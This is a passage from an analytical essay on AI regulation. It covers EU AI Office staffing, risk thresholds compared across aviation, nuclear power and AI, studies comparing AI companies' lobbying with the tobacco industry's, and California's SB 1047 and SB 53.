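The EU's AI Office has the opposite problem, with strong powers and few people to use them. It had 145 staff in July (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission told a member of the European Parliament that most of the office's safety unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The Commission has proposed 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 budget.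 If all of them joined the compliance and safety units, those units would have 110 people in total. A report by the think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030 (cited in Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The AI Office can also consult a panel of 60 independent experts (The Brussels Times, *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*).

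Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for stricter enforcement, told Soares that the AI Office should concentrate its roughly 35 enforcement staff on the few developers with the most capable models. That seems right, because if the staff were spread across every provider, nobody would know any one company well.

A large staff doesn't guarantee good regulation, as the FAA's thousands of safety employees didn't prevent the 737 MAX crashes. But an industry can gain from a weak regulator. According to the Los Angeles Times column, the cryptocurrency tycoon Sam Bankman-Fried asked Congress in 2022 to put his industry under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which was short of money, rather than the better-funded SEC. OpenAI has also named the agency it wants, CAISI, but it has asked policymakers to give that agency more money.

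### How much risk each regulator accepts

| Event | Rate | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| One aircraft system fails in a way that would probably destroy the aircraft | 1 in a billion per flight hour | Design limit |
| A person living near a reactor dies soon after an accident there | About 1 in 2 million per year | Regulator's goal |
| A reactor's core suffers severe damage | 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year | Regulator's benchmark |
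| AI causes human extinction | Above 10% within a decade, or roughly 1% per year | Evan Hubinger's personal estimate |
| Things go very badly with AI | 1 in 4, with no period given | Amodei's personal estimate |

In 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that a plant's neighbours should face a risk of prompt death from a reactor accident no higher than 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents. Americans' yearly risk of accidental death was about one in 2,000, so the goal was a yearly risk of no more than about one in 2 million. A similar goal covers deaths from cancer. Nobody can observe rates that low at a single plant, so the commission's staff use damage to the reactor's core as a more practical benchmark.

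The FDA sets no such number for medicines, because the risk it accepts depends on the disease. Cigarettes are at the other extreme, eventually killing about half of the people who keep smoking. The law allows this largely because adults, unlike a reactor's neighbours, choose the risk.

Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, the work of making models do what people intend. The Center for AI Safety reported his estimate in its newsletter in September 2026. If he is right, everyone on Earth has about a one in 100 chance of dying from AI each year, some 20,000 times the safety goal for people living near a nuclear reactor. Under the assumptions behind the aviation target, a passenger who stayed in the air all year would have less than a one in 1,000 chance of dying from a system failure. Among 8 billion people, a one in 100 risk means an average of 80 million deaths a year, ten times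 the number tobacco causes.

These comparisons mix different kinds of number. The aviation and nuclear figures are limits, which engineers compare with the failure rates of parts and can then check against experience. At least five power reactors, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, have suffered severe core damage in roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide. That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, which is worse than the American benchmark, but not drastically worse.

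Hubinger's 10% is a degree of belief. AI has never caused an extinction, so there is no record to check the figure against, and nobody has derived it from the failure rates of components. He also judged current models to be low-risk, so the figure concerns future systems and isn't a sensible reason for a regulator to reject today's chatbots. Amodei's figure covers a much vaguer set of outcomes, so it doesn't show that he is more worried than Hubinger.

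Such estimates could be biased in either direction. Anthropic attracts people who already think AI is dangerous, and a company may benefit if investors believe its product is extremely powerful. But senior employees also have reasons to play down the dangers of their employer's work.

No government has set a 10% risk of extinction as acceptable, and officials who let development continue presumably think the risk is far lower, so it is also misleading to say that governments "tolerate" it. The estimates are still some evidence, because they come from people who know the systems well. A sceptic could divide Hubinger's figure by 100 and still get one in 10,000 a year, which is 200 times the nuclear goal for individuals. The risk would meet that goal only if his figure were at least 20,000 times too high. Some people think it is, because they consider extinction by AI close to impossible, and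 no existing measurement could prove either side wrong.

### Recorded harm and the record of light rules

The simplest argument for light rules is that AI has so far killed very few people. Families have sued over deaths that they blame on chatbots, but smoking kills 1,200 Americans a day, and contaminated food kills about 3,000 a year by the usual official estimate. Judged by recorded deaths, food businesses should face more rules than AI developers.

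Recorded deaths are a good guide to dangers that recur at a steady rate, such as salmonella, but not to rare disasters. Commercial nuclear power has killed very few Americans, and hardly anyone concludes that it needs no regulator. However, engineers could show in detail how a reactor might melt down before one did. Descriptions of how AI might cause a catastrophe are much less precise, so the comparison with nuclear power supports some precaution more clearly than it supports nuclear-style licensing.

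Defenders of light rules also point to software and the internet, which grew into very valuable industries without anyone approving programs or websites in advance. On her blog, World Spirit Sock Puppet, the AI researcher Katja Grace suspects that this history explains why AI has so few rules. She writes that people see what happens on computers as ideas, which ought to be free and can't do anything by themselves. She likes being able to blog without a permit, but she asks whether governments would be as relaxed about companies that bred new living creatures as capable as humans at many tasks.

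A commenter on the post argued that banking is heavily regulated even though it mostly happens online, and that AI has few rules because it is new. The long delays in other industries support this argument. Grace's explanation may still account for part of the difference, since people who don't think of software as dangerous will be slower to ask for rules.

Ramzanali and Lenhart deny that light regulation of the internet worked well. They trace "regulatory debt", their term for relying on laws written for other purposes, to the 1970s. Congress passed a privacy law in 1974 but applied it only to federal agencies. It later added narrow laws, including one on video rental records after a reporter obtained those of Robert Bork, a Supreme Court nominee. The FTC used its general power over unfair or deceptive practices to fill some of the gaps. Ramzanali and Lenhart blame this approach for concentrated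 markets and widespread corporate surveillance, and note that AI developers now depend on the same data, cloud services and app stores.

They think the recent state laws add to the debt. They have similar doubts about Hassabis's standards body, which he modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body that oversees stockbrokers. FINRA can function only because Congress passed the laws it enforces and the SEC supervises it. They would prefer a new expert agency to enforce safety testing, competition and data protection together.

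Their argument is stronger on privacy and market power than on catastrophic risk, because regulating catastrophic risk needn't wait for Congress to fix 50 years of technology law. They concede that rules for a few frontier developers may be necessary now. An agency with all those duties would also face the economist Robin Hanson's objection to any AI regulator.

### Would the rules keep spreading?

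Hanson argues on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that AI rules could not stay confined to a few companies. The cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen roughly tenfold a year for four years, so ever more companies and countries can afford powerful AI. A regulator controlling every system above a given level of ability would have to cover more systems each year. No clear line separates AI from other software, so the rules might eventually cover most computing. Foreign developers would need supervision too, so he thinks such regulation would in effect require a world government.

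His figure is the cost of answering questions, not of building a model. Lindsey (2026), in *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, cites a projection that the cost of a training run of 10^26 operations will fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029. That is a fivefold fall in five years, much slower than tenfold a year. But better methods let developers achieve more with less computation, so the cost of reaching a given capability is probably falling faster than the projection implies.

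Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal avoids part of the problem by applying the rules to companies that spend more than a set amount each year on AI research and development or on computing power. If lawmakers raised that amount as the leading companies spent more, falling costs wouldn't bring thousands of smaller firms under the rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan also think a compute threshold can miss strong models. OpenAI's o1-mini almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations, yet it could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics.

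Hanson partly anticipated this reply. He accepts that if rules cover only the most powerful systems, they will loosen over time for any given level of ability, and that this makes sense if only the most powerful systems are dangerous. But if a billion-dollar model can help someone make a pathogen, a cheap model with the same ability a few years later is just as dangerous. Spending thresholds would miss the cheap model, so governments would need other defences, such as checks on companies that sell synthetic DNA.

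He adds that regulation works best against concrete harms in stable industries, and that people learn to control things by watching them. The second point is a good argument against a long ban but a weaker one against testing and incident reporting, which would help people learn from existing models. Hanson also accepts that unreliable regulation can be worth risking if the danger is bad enough, so his disagreement with Tegmark is largely about how likely AI is to escape human control.

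### The Red Flag Acts

Critics of early regulation often mention Britain's Red Flag Acts. The best known, from 1865, required any self-propelled vehicle on the road to have a crew of three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards in front with a red flag. It limited speed to four miles an hour on open roads and two in towns. As Lindsey recounts, Parliament was thinking of steam engines that weighed up to 14 tons and had already caused fatal accidents. Carriage operators and railway companies, which faced new competition, lobbied for strict limits.

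By the 1890s the same rules covered cars weighing about a ton. Parliament abolished the flag and raised the limit to 14 miles an hour in 1896. Commentators have long claimed that the Acts cost Britain its lead in car-making. Lindsey says proving this is beyond the scope of his article, and one of his sources for the belief is the parliamentary debate of 1865, held before the law could have had any effect. Karl Benz patented his petrol car in Germany in 1886, so Britain had no lead in petrol cars to lose, although the rules may well have slowed British firms trying to catch up.

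The Acts are better evidence against writing rules for one kind of machine and then failing to update them. A fixed compute threshold could become outdated in the same way. The Acts also show how rivals can use a safety law to hold back a newcomer, which is a reason to look at who lobbied for an AI rule.

Weak rules can fail too, and Lindsey's main example is steamboats. Congress passed a vague safety law in 1838, needed a much more specific one in 1852, and did not centralize enforcement until 1871. He concludes that regulators need technical expertise, central oversight and rules that can change.

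Regulating too early can do less harm than regulating too late. When British carmakers fell behind, Britons could still buy French cars. Millions of Americans died from smoking before Congress gave the FDA authority over cigarettes, although earlier product rules would have saved only some of them. Applying this to AI requires some caution, because the benefits of AI may be far larger than those of early cars, and delaying them could lead to deaths, as delays to some medicines did.

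### Why nobody has defined adequate regulation

Calling AI under-regulated requires some idea of how much regulation would be enough, but no government or research group has produced a definition that others accept. The best-known international indexes mostly count laws and national strategies, which is a poor measure of whether regulation is sufficient.

Cary Coglianese, a law professor who studies how regulators perform, distinguishes between what a regulator does, how companies respond and whether the underlying problem shrinks. The last matters most, and car safety officials can measure it by counting road deaths. A regulator that exists to prevent an AI catastrophe can't use the same method, because a year without one could mean that the rules worked, that the danger never existed or that everyone was lucky.

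Governments also have different priorities. The EU emphasizes fundamental rights, and the Trump administration wants to stay ahead of China. China's rules focus on political content, so a system could satisfy Beijing and still do almost nothing about the risks that worry Hubinger.

Banking offers a partial model. Under the Basel accords, a set of international agreements on bank regulation, regulators turned the vague aim of safe banks into a minimum ratio of capital to assets, which an auditor can check. Many banks that met the minimum shortly before the 2008 crisis still needed rescuing, but regulators had a specific number they could raise afterwards.

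A similar approach to AI could start with things officials can count, such as the share of frontier models that outsiders test before release, or the days between an incident and the first report to an authority. These measures would show whether a regulator was doing its job, but not whether that job was enough. To judge that, somebody has to choose an acceptable level of risk and decide what evidence would show that a developer had met it. British regulators did this for Concorde partly by guessing, and no legislature has yet chosen even a rough figure for AI.

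## Studies of whether AI companies use tobacco's methods

The evidence that tobacco companies ran a deliberate campaign comes from millions of pages of their own files. Researchers who study AI companies have had to rely on CVs, news reports, interviews and public submissions. Their studies are relevant to three claims that people often confuse: that AI companies use methods like those of tobacco companies, that they copied those methods on purpose, and that the methods have weakened the rules. Public records can show a resemblance fairly easily, but proving copying usually requires internal documents, and proving an effect requires comparing what lawmakers planned with what they passed.

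### Company money for academics who write on AI ethics

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) was the first systematic comparison of AI companies' methods with the tobacco industry's, and was presented at a conference on AI ethics in May 2021. Mohamed Abdalla, then a doctoral student in machine learning at the University of Toronto and a former Google intern, wrote it with his brother Moustafa, who was at Harvard Medical School. The title refers to Project Whitecoat, in which Philip Morris looked for European scientists without tobacco ties who might testify against limits on second-hand smoke.

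The brothers argued that tobacco companies paid universities because the money made the companies look responsible, gave them a say in university decisions and events, influenced which questions scientists studied, and helped them find friendly academics to use in public debates. The brothers then looked for signs of the same four effects at 14 technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, Facebook and OpenAI.

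"The Grey Hoodie Project" takes most of its figures from the published CVs of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. Funding sources could be established for 149 of them, of whom 77 (52%) had received a grant or award directly from a large technology company. Among professors who had published on AI ethics, 19 out of 33 (58%) had received such funding. When graduate funding and past jobs are also counted, 32 of those 33 had financial ties to the companies.

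Companies seem to fund ethicists about as often as they fund AI professors in general, so the 58% doesn't suggest that they target ethicists. Of the 83 AI professors whose funding the brothers could establish, 48 had taken company money, which is also 58%. On the broader measure the figure for ethicists is higher, at 97% against 88%, but in a group of 33 that is a difference of about three people. The funding of another 16 ethicists is unknown, and if none of them had taken company money, the 58% would fall to 39%.

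The brothers also found that all but one of the ethics workshops held from 2015 to 2019 at NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conference, had an organizer with current or recent ties to one of the companies. The other workshop featured the heads of AI at four big banks.

None of this shows that the money changed what anyone wrote, but there is better evidence of that in other fields. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, note that scientists with tobacco funding were less likely to find a link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer. They also describe "distraction" research, which is often sound but draws attention to other causes. Tobacco companies, for example, promoted work on asbestos, which does cause lung cancer. They argue that technology companies have similarly moved research on misinformation away from the design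 of their platforms and towards the behaviour of users. The equivalent for frontier models would be research that treats every danger as misuse and ignores how developers train and release the models.

Abdalla and Abdalla think money can bias research even if nobody intends it to. They do not claim that technology companies set out to influence academia, because they could not prove it. A few leaks do suggest intent. Google told its researchers to "strike a positive tone" in papers on its technology. Williams (2021) reports in *The paper has been very divisive* that a leaked document from October 2020 showed Google planned to use "academic allies" against the European Commission's competition plans. The Commission's plans concerned digital advertising, not AI models.

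The brothers admit that they chose tobacco partly to exploit readers' "negative gut reaction" to it. Early readers had insisted that peer review would protect research from its funders. Mentioning tobacco made them think harder, because medical journals had peer review too. Another conference rejected the paper as "conspiratorial". That seems unfair, because the brothers make no claim about intent, but a comparison chosen for its emotional force was likely to get that response. When it suited the company, Google had accepted that funders can influence research. In 2017 it questioned a campaign group's critical research because Oracle, a rival, was funding the group.

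### 27 mechanisms in 100 news articles

The most ambitious study so far is *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026). Abeba Birhane runs the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin. Seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss news reports about AI regulation. The team used these and earlier research on tobacco, oil and drug companies to list 27 "mechanisms" of capture.

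| Category | Mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Direct influence on policy | 4 | Lobbying, private meetings, political contributions |
| Conflicting involvement | 3 | Revolving door, officials who own shares in companies they oversee |
| Market influence | 4 | Writing standards in industry consortia, organizing small firms to oppose a rule |
| Elusion of law | 6 | Ignoring or misreading existing laws, retaliating against whistleblowers |
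| Epistemic and discourse influence | 10 | Sponsoring research, playing down risks, complaining of unfair treatment |

They then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. They drew 25 at random from a collection of 100 that researchers had shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters stories from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. The team started with 24,629 search results, kept Reuters stories with relevant words in the title, discarded unsuitable ones by hand, and sampled the 75 from the rest.

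Two researchers read each article and agreed on 249 instances of capture mechanisms, 79 in the forum articles and 170 in the Reuters ones. Only 11 articles contained none. The ten most common mechanisms made up half of all instances, and all ten involved shaping the debate, getting around existing law or influencing policy directly. In 49 articles the researchers also found an argument that served to justify capture, most often that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) or that rules are needless red tape (15). They concluded that policymakers should treat the AI industry's influence as an emergency.

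The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, a press announcement from one of the universities involved, opens with the claim that AI companies use "similar techniques to Big Tobacco, Big Pharma and Big Oil". The study is weak evidence for that. The researchers based their list of mechanisms partly on what tobacco, oil and drug companies had done, so anything they found with it was bound to resemble those industries' methods. They also didn't apply the list to any other industry. Airlines, farmers, wind turbine makers and some charities also lobby, sponsor events and complain about red tape. If the researchers had read 75 Reuters articles on wind power and found far fewer mechanisms, that would show something distinctive about AI companies.

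The count of 249 also depends heavily on the researchers' judgement. Before they discussed their answers, the two readers had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had at least one in common for another 44. For the remaining 35 they had none in common. Exact matches are hard to get with 27 labels, but two trained readers should have overlapped more often than that. They settled the differences by discussion and dropped any label they couldn't agree on, as is normal in this kind of research. In one article, a reader had marked a partnership between Mistral, a French AI company, and a German defence start-up as economic coercion of a government. The team removed the label after deciding that coercion needs an explicit threat.

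The frequencies depend just as much on who picked the articles. Lobbying appeared in 10 of the 25 articles from the researchers' forum (40%) but in only 2 of the 75 from Reuters (3%). For the revolving door, the figures were 24% and 5%. Neither set of articles shows how much lobbying takes place, because researchers who worry about capture naturally share stories about lobbyists, and most lobbying happens where no reporter can see it.

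Some of the definitions also assume what the study would need to prove. "Playing victim" means complaining of unfair rules, even when the rules are unfair. The claim that regulation stifles innovation may also be true, as the delays to beta blockers show. By Carpenter and Moss's test, such statements alone don't show capture. Birhane and colleagues say that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs, and that their results can't link any mechanism to a change in the rules.

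The study reports that the average article contained about three mechanisms in the period around the Paris summit, up from about two in the earlier periods. The increase might reflect bolder companies, but it might equally reflect Trump's return to office in January 2025, which gave Reuters more stories about governments siding with industry. The articles stop in March 2025, before any American state had a frontier AI law.

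The list is still a useful set of things to look for, particularly its category on eluding the law. Earlier research on capture concentrated on how companies shape new rules, but a company can also escape regulation by ignoring existing rules and arguing about them in court for years. Courts have not yet decided many of the disputes the study counts, such as those over copyright.

### What policy experts said in 2024

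Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts on AI policy who observe the industry's lobbying closely. The experts included a congressional staffer, academics and think tank staff, and most were in the United States. The researchers excluded anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models, so the industry could not give its side.

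The researchers' definition of capture, adapted partly from Carpenter, is much like Carpenter and Moss's test, so lobbying for a bad rule does not count as capture if it fails. They showed interviewees a table of mechanisms and asked which ones mattered in AI policy.

| Mechanism | Interviews that mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, for example by presenting regulation as a way to lose to China | 15 |
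| Lobbying and other direct advocacy | 13 |
| Influence through academics | 10 |
| Controlling what information officials get | 9 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |
| Obstructing procedures | 1 |
| Private threats | 0 |

AI companies looked least like tobacco companies in the rows at the bottom of the table. Philip Morris put "sand in the gears" of a federal risk assessment for two and a half years, but only one interviewee thought AI companies were obstructing procedures, specifically at bodies that write technical standards. There were few official procedures to obstruct in early 2024, so this could have changed since.

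Several interviewees described influence that involves no dishonesty. One said companies support people who already agree with them, "rather than paying them to change their view". Others said companies steer meetings towards engineering details, where they know more than the officials. One compared this to debating strategy with the military using the military's own statistics. A ban on bribes or false statements would not prevent any of this, and historians might never find clear evidence of wrongdoing in the companies' files.

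Most interviewees did not believe that the industry had already captured American AI policy, although many worried about its influence. Their main fear was weak rules or none, which Carpenter and Moss would call corrosive capture. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors. One of them thought this wasn't a goal yet because AI developers hadn't found a way to make money from their products, a reason that is now badly outdated.

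Seventeen interviews can show which methods informed people have noticed, but not how often companies use them. The table of mechanisms probably also prompted some answers that interviewees wouldn't have volunteered. Most interviewees thought it was too early to use the term "capture". Their view is still stronger evidence than a simple count of opinions, because they had good reason to notice capture.

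### Evidence that companies give to regulators

Since tobacco companies fought regulation partly with research, one might expect AI companies to send officials large numbers of technical studies. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026) tested something close to this. When an American agency proposes a rule or asks for information, anyone can send a written comment. The researchers collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests from ten agencies, and used language models to extract every source the comments cited.

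Businesses supplied less evidence than any other group except private individuals. Comments from universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as business comments of the same length, and university comments cited about eight times as many research articles. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses. The researchers suspect that companies write informal letters and leave the legal arguments to their trade associations.

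They had also expected businesses to cite their own work unusually often, as food companies did in an earlier study of consultations on public health. But only 16% of the research that businesses cited was their own, compared with 40% for universities. These figures contradict the paper's discussion section, which says that businesses refer most to their own research. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities.

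Tran and colleagues mention an earlier study of comments on the FDA's tobacco rules, which found that opponents relied more than supporters on sources that had conflicts of interest or weren't peer-reviewed. In the AI comments, the overall share of research that wasn't peer-reviewed did not differ reliably between businesses and other commenters. The tobacco study grouped commenters by opinion and the AI study grouped them by employer, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it doesn't support the comparison with tobacco.

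Companies may not need to put much in their comments because, as the researchers point out, they can also reach officials through lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress. The researchers also argue that an industry that calls for "evidence-based policymaking" while supplying little evidence may be trying to delay regulation. That would resemble the tobacco companies' repeated requests for more research. The study's business category includes every kind of company that commented, so it can't show that OpenAI or Google in particular did this. The researchers also couldn't measure any effect on the rules, since many of the 40 notices never led to a rule.

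### SOMO's six case studies

*Presenting the Big Tech Lobby Playbook*, by SOMO, a Dutch organisation that investigates multinational companies, sums up case studies of lobbying in the United States, the EU, Australia, Brazil, India and Kenya. It argues that large technology companies use the same strategies everywhere. They tell governments that regulation means falling behind, and pay think tanks and trade bodies to repeat it. They keep lobbying after a law has passed, and call on the US government to threaten tariffs.

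In the most striking examples, companies used their own services to fight proposed laws. In 2021, while the Australian government was preparing to make platforms pay for news, Meta blocked news in the country, along with the pages of some health departments and domestic violence shelters. The government weakened the plan within a week. In Brazil, Google put warnings about a disinformation bill in YouTube creators' dashboards, and legislators cancelled a vote on the bill.

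SOMO's best evidence is of companies switching off the news, which cigarette companies could not do. Only one of the laws it names, the EU's AI Act, is about AI. The others concern subjects such as payments for news, disinformation and ride-hailing fees, and some of the companies, such as Uber and Telegram, don't develop frontier models. Google and Meta do, and they could presumably use the same tactics against an AI law. SOMO also chose disputes in which the companies pushed hard, so we can't tell from its cases how often such pressure fails.

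SOMO says that tobacco companies were themselves imitating the way oil companies resisted action on climate change, but it does not say who established this. The claim can't be right as stated, because the cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in 1953, decades before any government proposed to act on climate change.

### Methods known from drug and oil companies

These researchers considered other industries besides tobacco. Birhane and colleagues reviewed earlier work and listed methods that drug companies use, including paying patient groups, funding think tanks and hiring former officials. Oil companies have sat on university boards, paid for professorships, advised on courses and recruited students.

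The closest thing in AI to a patient group funded by a drug company is the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, which asked child safety organisations to endorse a set of policies. According to Futurism's *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding*, which draws on reporting by the San Francisco Standard, lawyers working for OpenAI had founded the coalition, and the policies resembled a Californian proposal that OpenAI had backed. Organisers told the newspaper that nobody had mentioned OpenAI's role, and at least two organisations withdrew their support when they found out. A patient group that takes a drug company's money may still speak for real patients who want the drug, but a group that a company sets up itself is closer to the National Smokers Alliance. The main difference is that journalists exposed the coalition quickly.

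Medicine has a long record of sponsored research, and its studies tend to favour whoever paid for them. The FDA partly corrects for this by reanalysing drug trial data, but no agency does the same for AI research. Academics may also depend more on companies in AI than in medicine, because they often can't study AI models without a company's computing power or access to its models. Some professors hold a university post and a company job at once. These ties are mostly public, so they are closer to oil companies' arrangements with geology and engineering departments than to the tobacco industry's hidden payments.

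Hiring people from government is the easiest of these methods to document. SOMO reports that around three-quarters of Google's and Meta's accredited lobbyists in Brussels used to work for the EU or a member state. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees recalled that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had moved to Microsoft. Microsoft was the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI. The second seat may have been a favour or a coincidence, and nobody has shown that it changed a policy. Almost every regulated industry hires former officials, at least partly because they understand the rules.

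### The case for deliberate borrowing

The best-known admission that a technology company copied tobacco comes from Tim Kendall, Facebook's former director of monetization, who told a House of Representatives committee in September 2020 that Facebook "took a page from Big Tobacco's playbook". He meant that Facebook had tried to make its service addictive. Abdalla and Abdalla quote him in a footnote and correctly add that he was referring to the design of the product. He had left Facebook about ten years earlier, so he was describing its early days. His remark was not about AI models, or about lobbying, research funding or any other way of influencing governments. At most, it applies to chatbots that companies design to keep people talking.

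Apart from that, none of these studies offers direct evidence that AI companies copied tobacco companies. There is also a simple explanation for the resemblance that doesn't involve copying. An industry facing regulation has to persuade legislators, officials, scientists and voters, and there are only so many ways to do it. AI companies would probably turn to lobbying, friendly experts and sympathetic campaign groups even if none of their staff knew what tobacco companies had done.

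Historians can sometimes show that one industry borrowed another's methods, because a person or a document connects the two. For example, the tobacco companies' research committee hired its associate scientific director from a similar body that the sugar industry had set up. Similar evidence for AI might be a public relations firm that worked for both AI and tobacco companies, or a memo in which AI executives discuss the tobacco industry as a model.

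In 2020 Abdalla and Abdalla noted that no litigation had forced technology companies to reveal such files. That may be starting to change. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that Florida has sued OpenAI, that Character.AI has settled, and that courts have refused to extend to chatbots the legal immunity that websites have for their users' posts. Settlements usually end the exchange of documents before the public sees much, and suits about harm to users mostly produce documents on what a company knew about its product. Those documents could reveal that a company's public statements differed from what it knew privately, as tobacco companies' statements did in the 1950s. They are less likely to reveal a lobbying strategy, which came out in the tobacco cases partly because governments accused the companies of fraud.

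AI companies also differ from tobacco companies in what they say about the dangers of their products. Cigarette makers denied for decades that smoking was harmful. In August 2026 dozens of AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an open letter warning of AI-run cyberattacks, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants*.

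### Effects on the rules

| Study | Similar methods? | Deliberate copying? | Effect on rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdalla and Abdalla | Yes, in funding academics | Not claimed | Not studied |
| Birhane and colleagues | Yes, but with no other industry for comparison | Not studied | Not studied |
| Wei and colleagues | Some, though hardly any obstruction | Not studied | Most interviewees saw no capture yet |
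| Tran and colleagues | Little sign of flooding regulators with research | Not studied | Not measured |
| SOMO | Yes, plus new ones | Says that the tactics "echo" tobacco's | Yes, on news and disinformation laws |

Only the Australian and Brazilian cases come close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test. In Australia the industry's aim and actions were clear, and the plan changed in its favour within days. Anyone alleging capture would still have to show that the original plan was better for the public, and many economists thought that making platforms pay for links was a bad idea.

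No study in the table does this for a frontier AI law. To do so, researchers would have to follow particular clauses through successive drafts, find out who asked for each change, and argue that the earlier version served the public better. This is slow, but it can be done without secret files because drafts, votes and many lobbying records are public. Historians used the same method to learn that the meat packers got rid of inspection fees in 1906.

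*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at the request of Governor Newsom, uses the tobacco industry to show lawmakers what happens when companies keep their research on risks to themselves, but it doesn't accuse any AI company of a tobacco-style conspiracy. It recommends that companies disclose their internal risk assessments and that somebody independent check them, because tobacco companies managed to mislead the public even when good evidence was available. SB 53, which Newsom signed three months later, adopted the first recommendation but not the second.

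## Lobbying over United States AI laws, 2024 to 2026

Two American fights over AI rules have produced enough drafts, votes and spending reports to compare what companies wanted with what they got. In California, legislators passed a bill to hold developers responsible for catastrophes, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. In Washington, the industry and the Trump administration have tried since 2025 to stop states from making their own AI laws.

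### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. It also covered companies that spent at least $10 million modifying someone else's covered model, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

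The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* would have required developers to write a safety and security protocol, and be able to shut the model down completely, before training it. It would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a biological attack with mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. From 2026 it would also have required an outside audit every year.

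The state's Attorney General could have sued if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The law firm Pillsbury (2024) put the maximum fine at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. If that computing power cost $1 billion, the maximum would be $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one.

### Amendments, opponents and supporters

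Earlier drafts of the bill went further. The March version would have created a state body to oversee frontier models, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). In July Anthropic asked legislators to drop the new agency and bar the state from suing over poor safety practices before harm occurred. In August an Assembly committee removed the agency, leaving a smaller advisory board, and allowed lawsuits before harm only over imminent threats. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it still found parts "concerning or ambiguous", according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill* (2024).

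A company asked for particular changes to the bill and got most of them, which is unusually clear evidence of influence. It was also ordinary bargaining, since the company gave the bill qualified support in return. Whether the public lost out depends on how valuable the power to act before harm occurred was.

OpenAI and many others in Silicon Valley opposed the bill, according to *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024). OpenAI argued that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should regulate frontier models. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, also criticized it. The frontier developers disagreed with each other, as Elon Musk, who owns xAI, supported the bill (JURIST, 2024, *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth*).

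Opponents also said the bill would hurt start-ups. Wiener replied that most of them would never spend $100 million on training, which answers the complaint about direct costs. A better objection was that Meta and others might stop publishing the weights that start-ups build on, because they couldn't shut down copies that others had downloaded. The final text partly dealt with this by requiring developers to be able to shut down only the models they controlled.

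### The veto and the milder law that followed

Both houses passed the bill by about three to one, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (California Governor's Office, 2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. According to Legal Dive, he accepted that California might have to act alone but wanted rules based on evidence. He asked a group of academics to study the question. One of them was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed the bill.

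A year later he signed Wiener's SB 53, which also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, so his main stated objection can't explain why he accepted one bill and not the other. The bills differ much more in what they require of developers.

| Clause | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Developers above 10^26 operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue |
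| When most duties start | Before training | On release of a model |
| Limit on release | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | None |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down models it controls | None |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Cloud providers | Must identify customers able to train a covered model | No duties |
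| State oversight | Board of Frontier Models | No new board |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

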